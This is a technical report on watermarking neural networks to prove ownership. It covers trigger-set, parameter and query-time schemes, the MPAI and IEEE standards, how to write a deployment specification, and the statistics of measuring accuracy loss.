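# Requirements for a deployable model watermark: preserving accuracy, working across architectures and scaling to real-world data

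## What a model watermark is and what it must do

A model watermark is a hidden mark that the owner of a neural network puts into it so that they can later recognise the network, or a copy of it, with a secret key. The idea comes from the older practice of hiding marks in images and audio. A model watermark is meant to protect the trained model itself, meaning the millions or billions of numbers (weights) set by training. Training takes a lot of data, computing and skilled work, but the weights are very easy to copy. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) described what they believed to be the first such scheme in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, and many others have followed.

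Suppose a company trains an image classifier, a network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, and licenses it to a few customers. Months later, a stranger opens an online service that sorts the same kinds of pictures about as accurately and makes some of the same odd mistakes. The stranger may be running a customer's copy. Or they may have sent many thousands of pictures to the company's own service and trained a new network on the answers, which researchers call model extraction. They may also have done nothing wrong, since two teams that train similar networks on similar public data can easily end up with similar models.

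The company's marked model is called the source model. A surrogate model is a network that somebody derives from the source model by changing its weights or by training on its outputs. An independent model is a network that somebody trains for the same task without access to the source model. The watermark helps the company only if the test is positive on surrogates and negative on independent models.

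Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) describe two such disputes from 2024 in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*. In January, an anonymous user posted a large language model on the sharing site Hugging Face, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by an employee of a business partner. The same year, a team released Llama3-V, then withdrew it and admitted that it derived from another group's MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without proper credit.

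### Embedding, extracting and verifying

Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a systematic comparison of eleven watermarking schemes for image classifiers, describe all of them with the same few operations:

- Embed takes a secret key $T$, a message $m$ of $N$ bits and a model $M$, and returns the marked model $\hat{M}$.
- Extract takes the key and any model, and returns a message $\hat{m}$.
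- Verify compares $\hat{m}$ with $m$ and returns "yes" if enough of the bits agree.

"Enough" needs a number. The watermark success rate is the count of matching bits divided by the length of the message:

$$\Delta(\hat{m}, m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta(\hat{m}_i, m_i)$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 if the two bits are equal and 0 if they differ. The test is positive if $\Delta \geq \theta$, where $\theta$ is the detection threshold. Uchida and colleagues, for example, embedded 256 bits in one layer of a network and then set 80% of that layer's weights to zero. Two of the extracted bits were wrong, so the success rate was 254/256, or 99.2%. In the same study, 53.1% of the bits extracted from an unmarked network were wrong, about what random guessing would give.

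When the secret is a set of test inputs rather than a bit string, the success rate is the share of those inputs that produce the expected answer. Chance matches are less common in this case, because a classifier with ten classes matches a randomly chosen label only about one time in ten. A 50% success rate is therefore strong evidence of a watermark when the secret is a set of pictures, but no better than chance when it is a bit string, so the owner has to calculate $\theta$ for each scheme.

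### Where the mark sits

The best-known family of watermarks teaches the model odd answers to a few secret inputs. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) collected 100 abstract pictures unrelated to the classifier's task and gave each a random class, labelling one swirl of colour "automobile", for example. These pictures and their labels are the trigger set. They added two of the pictures to every training batch, and the finished model gave the secret label for all 100. An unmarked model agreed with the labels 7% of the time on a ten-class task and 1% of the time on a hundred-class task. The method works because large networks have more weights than their task requires and can also memorise a few arbitrary facts. Security researchers call this a backdoor. Some later schemes build the triggers from the model itself, using inputs close to the border between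 two of its classes.

A parameter watermark sits in the weights or internal activations and leaves the answers alone. Uchida and colleagues chose one layer with 64 filters of 576 weights each. They averaged the 64 filters, because anyone can reorder the filters without changing what the network does, and so obtained 576 numbers. Multiplying these by a secret matrix of random values gives 256 results, and each result reads as a 1 if it is zero or more and as a 0 otherwise. To make the right bits appear, they added a penalty to the training objective:

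$$E(w) = E_0(w) + \lambda E_R(w)$$

$E_0$ is the ordinary training loss, $E_R$ is a penalty that grows as bits come out wrong, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty (0.01 in the experiments). The random matrix spreads each bit over all 576 numbers. Tying each bit to a single number instead made the weights in that layer bunch up in a way that an inspector could notice.

The third family leaves the source model unchanged and alters a few of its answers at query time. It suits a company that sells predictions and keeps the weights on its own servers. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) places a small component in front of the service. For each incoming picture, the component computes a number that looks random to anyone without the key, and if the number falls below a limit, the client receives a wrong class. Fewer than 0.5% of queries are altered, and the same picture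 always gets the same answer. A surrogate trained on these answers also learns the wrong ones, which the company can then use as a trigger set. Because the altered queries differ from client to client, a positive test also identifies the client. Honest clients lose 0.03% to 0.5% in accuracy. The approach doesn't protect against theft of the weights, since they contain no watermark.

### Checking a suspect

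The stranger's service in the example returns only predictions. The company can send it the trigger pictures, which is called black-box verification. To read a parameter watermark, the company needs the weights, which is called white-box verification. Boenisch, in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, considers access to the weights an unrealistic assumption in many cases. A thief who rents out a stolen model has a strong incentive to withhold them. Both terms describe the verifier's access to the suspect model. The owner always has full access to the source model, as *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) states explicitly.

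Marks also differ in how much they convey. A zero-bit watermark shows only that it is present. If every trigger has the same secret label, for instance, the company learns only that the stranger's model is a copy. A multi-bit watermark carries a message, so the company could write a different serial number into each customer's copy. Ten bits are enough to distinguish 1,024 customers. Uchida and colleagues suggest briefly training each copy further to add an individual mark before it ships. Li, Wang and Barni (2021) observe in *A survey of Deep Neural Network watermarking techniques* that most black-box schemes are zero-bit, because a model's final answers have less room for a message than its weights do.

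### Content watermarks and fingerprints

A model watermark is used to trace a model, while a content watermark is used to trace what a model produces. A content watermark, such as a statistical pattern in generated text, lets someone check later whether an essay or image came from an AI system. The signal can be trained into a language model's weights, but Xu and colleagues still class such methods as text watermarks because the aim is to trace the text.

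A passive fingerprint can also trace a model, but the owner plants nothing in it. Instead, they record how the finished network behaves, for example on inputs near its decision boundaries, and check whether a suspect model behaves the same way. MPAI (2026), a standards body for AI-based data coding, classes methods that alter the weights as watermarking and those that leave them unchanged as fingerprinting. Fingerprinting therefore does not reduce accuracy, and the owner can do it after release. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) lists the inability to add a watermark to copies that others already have as one of the main limitations of watermarking.

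Writers on language models do not follow this distinction. Xu and colleagues call both kinds "fingerprints" and separate them into "invasive" and "intrinsic". A secret prompt and response that an owner trains into a language model is usually called a fingerprint, though it is a watermark by MPAI's definition. "Planted fingerprint" is the clearer term for this pair, which works like a trigger set. The confusion predates language models. Lukas and colleagues had to reclassify DeepMarks, a scheme for image classifiers, because its inventors called it a fingerprint even though it writes a message into the weights.

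### The requirements

Lukas and colleagues list six properties of an ideal scheme:

- Fidelity: the marked model does its ordinary task nearly as well as it would without the mark.
- Robustness: surrogate models still test positive.
- Integrity: independent models do not test positive.
- Capacity: the model can carry a long message, or many separate marks.
- Efficiency: embedding and checking take little time and computing.
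- Undetectability: nobody without the key can easily discover the mark.

Researchers usually measure fidelity by embedding loss, the unmarked model's test accuracy minus the marked model's, in percentage points. In Adi and colleagues' trigger-set experiment, the hundred-class model trained on the triggers from the start scored 73.67%, compared with 74.01% for the unmarked model, an embedding loss of 0.34 points. On the ten-class task, the marked model scored 0.39 points higher than the unmarked one. Differences this small may only reflect variation between training runs.

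Robustness means surviving the changes that honest licensees make to a model, as well as those made by thieves. Licensees' changes include fine-tuning (further training on new data), pruning, which MPAI defines as setting the smallest weights to zero, and quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Boenisch adds a seventh requirement, generality, as do Li and colleagues. It means that the same method works on different datasets and on different architectures (the ways a network's layers are arranged).

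Terminology varies between papers, so a buyer comparing schemes has to check how each one defines its terms. In Boenisch's review, "reliability" means that stolen copies test positive. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, it also includes unrelated models testing negative. For bit-string watermarks, Li and colleagues use "integrity" to mean that the message can be recovered without errors from an unmodified model.

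Most of the research has focused on robustness, which is of little use on its own. Lukas and colleagues point out that a zero-bit scheme can trivially satisfy their formal definition of robustness if its extraction procedure returns "present" for every model. Boenisch notes that such a test would catch every thief but also accuse many honest developers. A watermark could also survive every attack but reduce accuracy so much that no customer wants the model. In any case, none of the eleven schemes that Lukas and colleagues tested withstood every attempt at removal. The engineering association IEEE (2026) has adopted an MPAI specification as IEEE 3309-2026, which sets out how to evaluate detection after modification, the computation required and the effect on the model's performance, but not false accusations.

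### Why fidelity, robustness and capacity conflict

Li and colleagues draw these three requirements as the corners of a triangle. All three depend on the network's spare capacity. Because the network has more weights than it needs, many different settings of the weights do the job about equally well, and embedding a watermark means choosing one that also encodes the message. Each additional bit leaves fewer settings to choose from. Making a bit durable does too, because the owner must spread it over many weights or add spare bits for error correction. Once the spare capacity runs out, either some bits are read incorrectly or accuracy falls.

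The parameter watermark of Uchida and colleagues shows the trade-offs among capacity, durability and accuracy. Li and colleagues report that in a layer with 576 averaged weights, 1,024 bits came back without error, but 28% of a 2,048-bit message was wrong. A layer with 2,304 averaged weights held 2,048 bits without error. The mark was also more durable in the larger layer. After a second 256-bit mark was written into the same layer, 30.9% of the first mark's bits were wrong in the small layer and only 0.4% in the large one. The loss of accuracy is clearest where Uchida and colleagues wrote the mark into a finished network without training it further on its task. The unmarked network had a test error of 8.04%. Embedding the mark weakly raised this to 8.52% and left a third of the bits wrong, while embedding it strongly enough to set every bit correctly raised it to 10.57%.

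A trigger set can also be too large or too small. When *Knowledge-Free Black-Box Watermark and Ownership Proof for Image Classification Neural Networks* (2022) increased the number of triggers from 50 to 1,000, the models still answered the triggers correctly, but their accuracy on normal images fell, more on some datasets than on others. If the set is very small, an unrelated model or a false claimant could match it by chance.

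The three requirements can still be met together. A network with a 256-bit mark in the small layer had a test error of 7.97%, no worse than the unmarked network's, and every bit was still correct after 65% of the layer's weights were pruned. The requirements conflict when an owner wants a long message or a mark that survives harsher treatment. *Revisiting the Information Capacity of Neural Network Watermarks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines capacity by what remains readable after somebody overwrites the mark, and proposes several rounds of verification for messages that exceed it.

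### The benchmark datasets

Most published results on classifier watermarks come from three collections of labelled photographs. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes the two small ones. ImageNet publishes statistics for the third, its most widely used subset, which served as the dataset for a yearly recognition contest.

| Dataset | Training images | Held-out images | Classes | Image size in pixels |
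|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 32 × 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 32 × 32 |
| ImageNet (contest subset) | 1,281,167 | 150,000 | 1,000 | varies; usually cropped to 224 × 224 |

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and its classes are as different as frogs and trucks. CIFAR-100 has 500 per class, and ImageNet has between 732 and 1,300. A cropped ImageNet picture has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR picture, so training and watermarking a model both take far more computation. Uchida and colleagues worked only at the small scale, shrinking their second dataset, Caltech-101, from roughly 300 × 200 pixels to 32 × 32. Adi and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and Lukas and colleagues ran their comparison on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

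## Choosing a scheme and writing its specification

An owner must choose a watermark before release because they can't add one to copies that other people already hold. The choice depends mostly on who will hold the weights, who will check a suspect model and with what access, whether each customer needs a separate mark, and what honest users will do to the model.

If the weights stay on the owner's servers, the owner can watermark the model's answers. Once a customer or a phone has the weights, the watermark has to be in the weights. The first check of a suspect model is usually black-box, but a later check may have to convince a court. For this, Szyller and colleagues have the owner confidentially give the trigger set and the source model to a trusted judge, who repeats the test. *Regulating Ownership Verification for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes that most schemes focus on embedding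 the watermark and neglect the verification protocol. It proposes protocols for proving ownership, for models that several parties train together, and for transferring a model to a new owner.

Giving each customer's copy its own mark lets the owner identify who leaked a copy, but the owner has to repeat the embedding for every copy and record which customer received which mark. The mark also needs to survive fine-tuning and quantisation, because customers may do either without trying to remove it.

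### A service that only answers queries

DAWN, the query-time scheme of Szyller and colleagues, fits this situation, and the owner can add it without retraining the model. The number that it computes for each incoming picture $x$ is a 256-bit hash made with a secret key $K$. The first 128 bits decide whether to alter the answer:

$$\text{alter the answer to } x \text{ if } \mathrm{HMAC}(K, x)_{0\ldots127} < r \cdot 2^{128}$$

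Here $r$ is the share of answers that the owner is willing to alter. DAWN uses the remaining 128 bits to choose the wrong answer. They serve as a key for shuffling the highest class probabilities, so the probability for "truck" may be assigned to "ship". None of this depends on the client, so the same picture gets the same answer whoever sends it.

Similar pictures must also get the same answer. Changing one pixel changes the hash completely, so a client could see one picture labelled "ship" and a nearly identical one labelled "truck". To prevent this, Szyller and colleagues hash a summary of the picture instead of its pixels. They take the activations of a middle layer of the source model and set each one to 1 or 0, depending on whether it is above or below its median over training data. They tested this on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, with ten slightly disturbed versions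 of each of 10,000 pictures. For the pictures with altered answers, the summary and the model's own prediction both stayed the same in 85% to 93% of cases, and in 74% under the strongest disturbance. In all their other experiments they switched this step off and hashed the raw picture, so their accuracy and surrogate results come from a simpler version of DAWN than an owner would deploy and do not show how the summary behaves with photographs.

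To set $r$, the owner divides the number of triggers that a convincing test requires by the number of queries that a thief would need to train a usable surrogate. Szyller and colleagues took the query numbers from published extraction experiments. They assumed a service with a million clients, a detection threshold of 50% and a chance of less than $2^{-64}$ that any of the million marks matches by accident. Four of their six classifiers show how the share depends on the task:

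| Classifier | Classes | Queries used to copy it | Triggers required | Answers altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), small network | 10 | 25,600 | 109 | 0.426% |
| CIFAR-10, 34-layer network | 10 | 100,000 | 109 | 0.109% |
| Traffic signs, 34-layer network | 43 | 100,000 | 47 | 0.047% |
| Caltech-256 photographs, 34-layer network | 256 | 100,000 | 27 | 0.027% |

The loss of accuracy is $r$ times the model's accuracy, and Szyller and colleagues put the loss at 0.03% to 0.5%. For example, the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 classifier in the table falls from 94.66% to about 94.6%.

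Any client's query may get a deliberately wrong answer, because DAWN cannot tell thieves from honest users. A client who sends a million pictures to the CIFAR-10 service receives about 1,090 such answers and cannot know which ones they are. A photo-sorting app can tolerate this. Szyller and colleagues mention medical imaging as a field where thieves would struggle to find enough data to remove the mark, but a deliberately wrong answer there would be very hard to defend.

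The six surrogates made by two kinds of model extraction repeated 71% to 100% of the altered answers, well above the 50% threshold, so the mark reached all of them. These results depend on a good estimate of how many queries a thief needs, since a thief who needs only half as many collects only half as many triggers. Clients who share the work also split the triggers, and the owner must then raise $r$. For the Caltech-256 model, Szyller and colleagues calculate that the owner could still identify 35 cooperating clients at a loss below 1%. However, two clients who send the same public pictures receive the same altered answers, so the mark cannot tell them apart. Further training also removed the mark from surrogates when the thief had unlimited natural data, but not when data was scarce.

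DAWN does not help if the weights file leaks, as in the Mistral case, because it leaves the weights unmarked. An owner worried about leaks also needs a trigger set or a parameter watermark in the weights.

### Weights licensed to a few customers

With a handful of licensees, each copy can carry its own message, and the contract can give the owner the right to inspect the weights. A parameter watermark suits both, provided that it does not require a training run for each customer. Pagnotta, Hitaj and colleagues (2022), in *TATTOOED*, write the message into finished weights by addition:

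$$W_{\text{marked}} = W + \gamma\, C\, b$$

The vector $b$ holds the message as values of +1 and −1. Each column of $C$ is a secret random pattern of +1 and −1 with one entry per selected weight, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the mark. To read a bit, the owner subtracts the original weights $W$ from the suspect model's weights and checks whether the difference correlates positively or negatively with that bit's pattern. An error-correcting code repairs misread bits. Marking ten copies takes ten such additions. However, the owner must keep the unmarked weights safe for as long as a dispute is possible, because the mark can't be read without them.

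Pagnotta and colleagues report that the whole message remained after fine-tuning and pruning changed up to 99% of the weights. They count a mark as present when at least 90% of its bits match.

With this choice, the owner cannot check a model through an interface, such as the stranger's online service in the opening example. If all the copies also share a trigger set, the owner can show that the service runs a copy, and then identify the customer from the parameter message once the weights are available. In tests by MPAI, embedding a trigger set lengthened training by about 63%, against 17% for a parameter watermark of the kind Uchida and colleagues introduced. Both marks use the same spare capacity, so the owner has to measure accuracy on a model that carries both. The owner cannot use query-time marking here because the customers run the model themselves.

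### Openly published weights

When a model's weights are published, everybody downloads the same file, so no mark can identify a particular user. The owner can still show that a later model descends from the published one, which matters when a licence requires credit, as in the Llama3-V dispute. A parameter watermark is enough for this if the descendant's weights are also published, but a descendant available only through an interface requires a trigger set. A trigger is no longer secret once the owner shows it in public, so the owner should hold some back for the next dispute.

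The owner of a published model cannot negotiate with users over how they may modify it. An owner who licenses a model to twelve customers can specify that pruning beyond a certain level voids any guarantee, but the public will fine-tune, prune and quantise a published model as it likes, so the watermark has to survive any change that leaves the model useful.

Publishing the weights also makes rival ownership claims easy, because anyone can write their own mark into the file. In *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, Yao, Song and Jin (2026) designed a parameter watermark to withstand forged and overwritten marks, and tested it on 13 convolutional and transformer architectures. With any scheme, a record made before release helps the owner answer rival claims. In the procedure Szyller and colleagues propose, the owner posts cryptographic hashes of the model and the mark on a public, time-stamped board,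 and whoever has the earlier entry wins a dispute. The hashes reveal neither the model nor the mark, and the procedure works for both published weights and models offered as a service.

### A model on edge devices

A company that ships its classifier inside phones or cameras may need thousands of distinct copies. Leroux, Vanassche and Simoens developed a scheme for this case in *Multi-bit, Black-box Watermarking of Deep Neural Networks in Embedded Applications*. An ordinary trigger-set scheme would need a new set for every device, and the owner would have to try every set on a suspect model. Their scheme uses the same 30 trigger pictures for every device and varies the answers from device to device.

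The scheme divides the classes into two groups, such as vehicles and animals, one standing for bit 0 and the other for bit 1. To make a trigger, it averages two training pictures, one from each group, and adjusts the result until the model is equally confident in both pictures' classes. The trigger then lies on the border between those classes, so a few seconds of further training can push it to either side. Thirty triggers give a 30-bit serial number, enough for about a billion devices, and the owner reads it with 30 queries.

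Embedding one serial number took 8 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 47 seconds on ImageNet. At the ImageNet speed, one machine would need about 54 days to mark models for 100,000 devices, which is manageable if the owner spreads the work across machines. The loss of accuracy is a bigger problem. Accuracy fell 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 (93.2% to 91.8%) and 2 points on ImageNet (79.5% to 77.5%), while Leroux and colleagues give a typical loss of 0.1% for Blackmarks, a related scheme that marks only one model at a time.

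The serial numbers are also fragile. Ordinary fine-tuning flipped up to two of the 30 bits on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and up to three on ImageNet. If the company has used every possible number, a single flipped bit would lead it to accuse the owner of a different device. Leroux and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, but a standard error-correcting code that repairs three wrong bits out of 30 leaves only 32,768 usable numbers instead of about a billion. Larger fleets need more triggers, or one number per batch of devices. Leroux and colleagues did not test quantisation (storing the weights with fewer bits), which is the most likely change on a phone. An owner should therefore quantise first and check the mark on the file that ships.

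### MPAI's use cases and requirements

These release situations are close to those MPAI considered when it began to standardise the field. A use-case document that preceded its first specification distinguishes four parties: the owner, the provider of the watermarking technology, the customer who builds a product on the network, and the end-user. The message may identify the owner and the customer, and the customer may add an identifier for each end-user to discourage sharing. It may also identify the network itself, as a DOI identifies an article. Another use case calls for a fragile mark that breaks when anybody modifies the network, so that the owner can detect tampering. MPAI calls this check "integrity", a use of the term unrelated to false accusations.

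The same document states four functional requirements, each as a test. A tester gives the provider $M$ unmarked networks and $D$ messages, and the provider returns $M \times D$ marked networks.

- Performance impact: the tester runs the marked and unmarked networks on the same test data and compares the quality of their results.
- Detection: the tester modifies all $M \times (D+1)$ networks, marked and unmarked, and counts missed marks and false alarms.
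- Decoding: the tester reads the message from the modified networks and counts the wrong symbols.
- Processing cost: the tester records the time and computing resources for embedding, detecting and decoding.

The current version of the method, MPAI's *Neural Network Traceability* (2025), keeps this structure and adds 95% confidence limits for the processing required. Its list of modifications now includes knowledge distillation, in which somebody trains a new network on the marked network's outputs. MPAI's terms need care in a contract because MPAI calls anyone who modifies the network an "attacker", even a licensee who prunes it with permission.

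An owner who copies MPAI's procedure into a specification should change some details. The procedure understates the false-alarm ratio because it divides the number of false alarms by all $M \times (D+1)$ networks, although only $M$ of these are unmarked. With 10 networks and 9 messages, a detector that wrongly flags every unmarked network would have a false-alarm ratio of 10%. The provider also starts from these unmarked networks, so the test includes no model from an unrelated developer. As written, the procedure also averages decoding errors over the unmarked networks, which have no message to read. The specification further requires data sets with at least ten times as many entries as the network has weights. If an entry means a picture, a network with 21 million weights would need 210 million pictures, while ImageNet's contest subset has 1.28 million for training. MPAI uses CIFAR-10 for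 its own classifier tests.

MPAI standardises how to measure but sets no pass thresholds, leaving the owner to decide how much lost accuracy or how many missed watermarks are acceptable.

MPAI (2026) lists three specifications so far. IEEE (2024) adopted the first, from January 2023, as IEEE 3304. The second, on traceability, dates from November 2024 and also covers passive fingerprints. IEEE published it as IEEE 3309-2026 on 24 June 2026. IEEE adopted version 1, but MPAI's current version is 1.1, so a contract should state which one applies. The third, approved in May 2026, applies the method to three specific techniques, and MPAI has submitted it to IEEE for adoption as P3315. Other current work concerns content watermarks. The ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, is drafting guidance for uses such as live video and large-scale content distribution, and JPEG Trust is preparing a benchmark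 for watermarks in media files.

### The specification

For each requirement, a usable specification states the quantity to measure, the data to measure it on, the limit, and the confidence required that the limit is met. Suppose the company in the opening example licenses a 1,000-class classifier to 12 customers. All copies share 100 trigger pictures, and each carries its own 256-bit message in its parameters. Ordinary handling means five changes: fine-tuning for a tenth and for half of the original training epochs, pruning half of the weights, and quantising to 8 and to 4 bits. The limits below are illustrative and do not come from a standard.

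| Requirement | Quantity | Test data | Limit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance impact | Embedding loss with both marks present | 50,000 labelled pictures that neither model saw in training | 0.5 points | The upper end of the 95% interval meets the limit |
| Detection | Copies that test negative on the triggers | 60 copies: 12 customers × 5 changes | 0 of 60 | 95% that fewer than 5% go undetected |
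| False alarms | Independent models that test positive | 30 independent models of several architectures | 0 of 30, and a calculated chance match below one in a million | 95% that the rate is below 10%, from the count alone |
| Decoding | Wrong bits in the customer's message | The same 60 copies | 25 of 256 in any copy | Correct customer in all 60 |
| Processing cost | Time to write one message; time to check one suspect | 12 runs of each on one named GPU | 1 hour; 10 minutes | The upper 95% limit of the mean meets the limit |

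The limit on performance impact excludes some schemes, such as the edge-device scheme of Leroux and colleagues, which loses two points of accuracy on ImageNet. An owner who needs thousands of serial numbers must therefore either accept a looser limit or find another scheme.

The false-alarm line has two parts because counting false alarms cannot establish a very low rate. Thirty clean results only rule out rates above about 10%, and ruling out rates above one in a million would take roughly three million independent models. The owner therefore has to calculate the chance of an accidental match and use the 30 models to check that the calculation is not badly wrong. The detection line covers only one trained model, because all 60 copies descend from it, so the company has to repeat the test if it retrains the classifier.

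Twenty-five wrong bits are acceptable because two random 256-bit messages differ in about 128 places, so that many errors cannot turn one customer's message into another's. MPAI's ranges for ordinary changes extend to pruning 90% of the weights and to quantising to 2 bits, at which point the classifiers in its own tests made more than twice as many errors as before. When listing ordinary changes for licensed copies, the owner can leave out those that ruin the model, because no customer would make them.

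The ten watermark requirements listed by Pagnotta and colleagues include some that cannot be expressed as a number, such as secrecy and a strong link between the mark and its owner. For these, the specification should state who keeps the key, the trigger pictures and the unmarked weights, and where the company registered their hashes before it sent out the first copy of the model.

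## Measuring what the watermark costs in accuracy

The company with 12 licensees decided to accept an embedding loss of at most 0.5 points. Researchers often report smaller losses, but differences this small can also come from the choice of test pictures, chance in training or an unfair comparison. Lukas and colleagues measure embedding loss on labelled pictures that neither the marked nor the unmarked model has seen in training. A negative value means the marked model scored higher. A language model has no single test accuracy, so its owner has to compare scores on several benchmarks.

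### Points and percentages

The relative loss is the loss in points divided by the unmarked model's accuracy. A fall from 94% to 93% is a loss of 1 point, or 1.1% in relative terms, so the distinction hardly matters for an accurate model, but it matters much more on harder tasks. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) tests watermarks that an owner plants by altering some of the training images, in networks that learn from unlabelled images. With one scheme, SSL-Backdoor, a network's accuracy on ImageNet100 (a 100-class subset of ImageNet) fell from 43.26% to 39.14%, which the study reports as "a 4.12% decrease". The loss is 4.12 points, or 9.5% of the original accuracy. Under a contract that allows "a 5% loss", this model would pass if the limit is in points and fail if it is relative.

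The accuracy lost to the watermark doubled after the network was fine-tuned on another task. The unmarked network then scored 48.62% and the marked one 40.46%, a gap of 8.16 points. An owner who expects customers to fine-tune a model should therefore measure the loss both before and after fine-tuning.

Fidelity scores also need careful reading, because they don't measure the accuracy lost by embedding a watermark. In that study, "fidelity" means how closely the altered training pictures resemble the originals. SSL-Backdoor scores very well on this for ImageNet100, even though it lowered the network's accuracy by 4 points on that dataset. *Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses "fidelity" for the share of test inputs on which a stolen copy and its source model give the same label.

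### Choosing what to compare

The unmarked model in the comparison should be the one the owner would ship if there were no watermark. Usually it has the same architecture, training data and number of epochs as the marked model, but the training recipe may differ. For example, data augmentation, which means training on randomly shifted or flipped copies of the pictures, usually raises accuracy, but not every watermark works with it. Xiao and colleagues found that margin-based watermarking, a trigger-set scheme, lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by more than 10 points, mainly because the scheme does not work with augmentation. If they had also trained the unmarked model without augmentation, the comparison would have left out much of the accuracy the owner loses by using the watermark.

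Two training runs with identical settings but different random seeds end at different accuracies, because the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the pictures. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of $s$ points, and the owner trains $k$ marked and $k$ unmarked models, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is $s\sqrt{2/k}$. With five models of each kind and $s = 1$, the standard error is 0.63 points, which is too large to detect a loss of 0.5 points. With $s = 0.3$, it is 0.19 points.

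To choose a watermarking scheme, the owner needs to know whether it tends to reduce accuracy, which can be tested by repeating the comparison with several random seeds. Before approving a particular marked model, the owner also needs to know whether it is less accurate than the unmarked model it replaces. The owner can check this by running both models on the same test images and comparing their results image by image.

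### How much of a small loss is noise

A test set is a sample, so a measured accuracy has an error even when the model is fixed. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ pictures the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model with 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the standard error is 0.24 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent measurements is $\sqrt{2}$ times that, or 0.34 points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side, so a reported loss of 0.2 points is consistent with anything from a gain of 0.46 points to a loss of 0.86.

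ImageNet has 50,000 validation pictures, but accuracy estimates are noisier when the accuracy is nearer 50%. At 76% accuracy, the standard error is 0.19 points for one model and 0.27 for the difference between two, so the upper end of the 95% interval lies 0.53 points above the measured loss. The company's specification requires the upper end to stay within 0.5 points, so even a watermark with a measured loss of zero would fail.

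Comparing the models picture by picture solves most of this problem. Pictures that both models get right, or both get wrong, tell the owner nothing about the difference. Let $b$ be the number of pictures that only the unmarked model gets right and $c$ the number that only the marked model gets right. Then

$$L_{\text{embed}} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

Suppose that $b$ is 1,050 and $c$ is 950 on the 50,000 ImageNet pictures. The loss is again 0.2 points, but the standard error is only 0.09, which puts the upper end of the interval at about 0.38, so the model passes. The gain in precision is greatest when the owner adds the mark by fine-tuning a finished model, because the two versions then agree on most pictures. Two networks trained from different seeds disagree more often, so the interval is wider.

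Small gains in accuracy should be treated the same way as small losses, and an apparent gain of a fraction of a point is not a good reason to choose a watermark. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Heng and colleagues, 2025) compared five trigger-set schemes with unmarked models trained under the same settings on CIFAR-10. Some of the marked vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, scored above the unmarked one's 77.06%.

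### Why entangled watermarks cost more

An ordinary trigger set often reduces accuracy too little to measure, because the network handles the triggers separately from its ordinary task. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) shows this in a network with 32 hidden neurons, trained to read digits and to recognize a trigger, a white square in the corner. Ordinary digits and trigger digits activated different neurons. This separation also causes the watermark's main weakness. A thief who trains a surrogate on the network's answers to ordinary pictures never uses the trigger neurons, so the surrogate doesn't inherit the watermark.

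Their scheme, entangled watermark embedding (EWE), makes the network use the same features for both. The owner picks a source class and a target class, adds a small pattern to pictures of the source class and labels them as the target class. A "1" with a white square might become a "9". After every few ordinary batches, training includes one batch that mixes these trigger pictures with ordinary pictures of the target class. On the mixed batch the loss function is

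$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE}(X,Y) - \kappa \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathrm{SNNL}\left([X_w^{(l)}, X_{c_T}^{(l)}],\, Y',\, T^{(l)}\right)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the usual classification loss. $X_w^{(l)}$ and $X_{c_T}^{(l)}$ are the activations in layer $l$ for the trigger pictures and for the ordinary target-class pictures, and $Y'$ records which group each picture belongs to. On ordinary batches $\kappa$ is zero. SNNL, the soft nearest neighbour loss, measures how well the two groups separate:

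$$\mathrm{SNNL}(X,Y,T) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\sum_{j \neq i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{-\|x_i - x_j\|^2/T}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-\|x_i - x_k\|^2/T}}$$

For each picture, every other picture gets a weight that shrinks with distance, at a rate set by the temperature $T$. The fraction is the share of the total weight that comes from the picture's own group. If the groups form two separate clusters, the fraction is close to 1 and the SNNL is close to 0. If two equally large groups mix completely, the fraction is about one half and the SNNL is about 0.69. The total loss subtracts the SNNL, so training rewards mixing. The network must then process a marked "1" much like a "9" while still telling ordinary 1s from 9s.

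The weight $\kappa$ controls the trade-off between accuracy and watermark success. Jia and colleagues found that values around 10 gave accuracy similar to an unmarked model's and a watermark success rate of about 40%. At much larger values the success rate approached 100%, but accuracy fell significantly. The number of ordinary batches per trigger batch involves the same trade-off. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, the watermark did not reach surrogates when there were more than three ordinary batches for each trigger batch, and accuracy dropped sharply when there was less than one.

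Jia and colleagues compare EWE with a model that carries an ordinary trigger set:

| Task and network | Accuracy with ordinary triggers | Accuracy with EWE | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, plain convolutional | 99.03% | 98.91% | 0.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST, plain convolutional | 90.48% | 90.31% | 0.17 |
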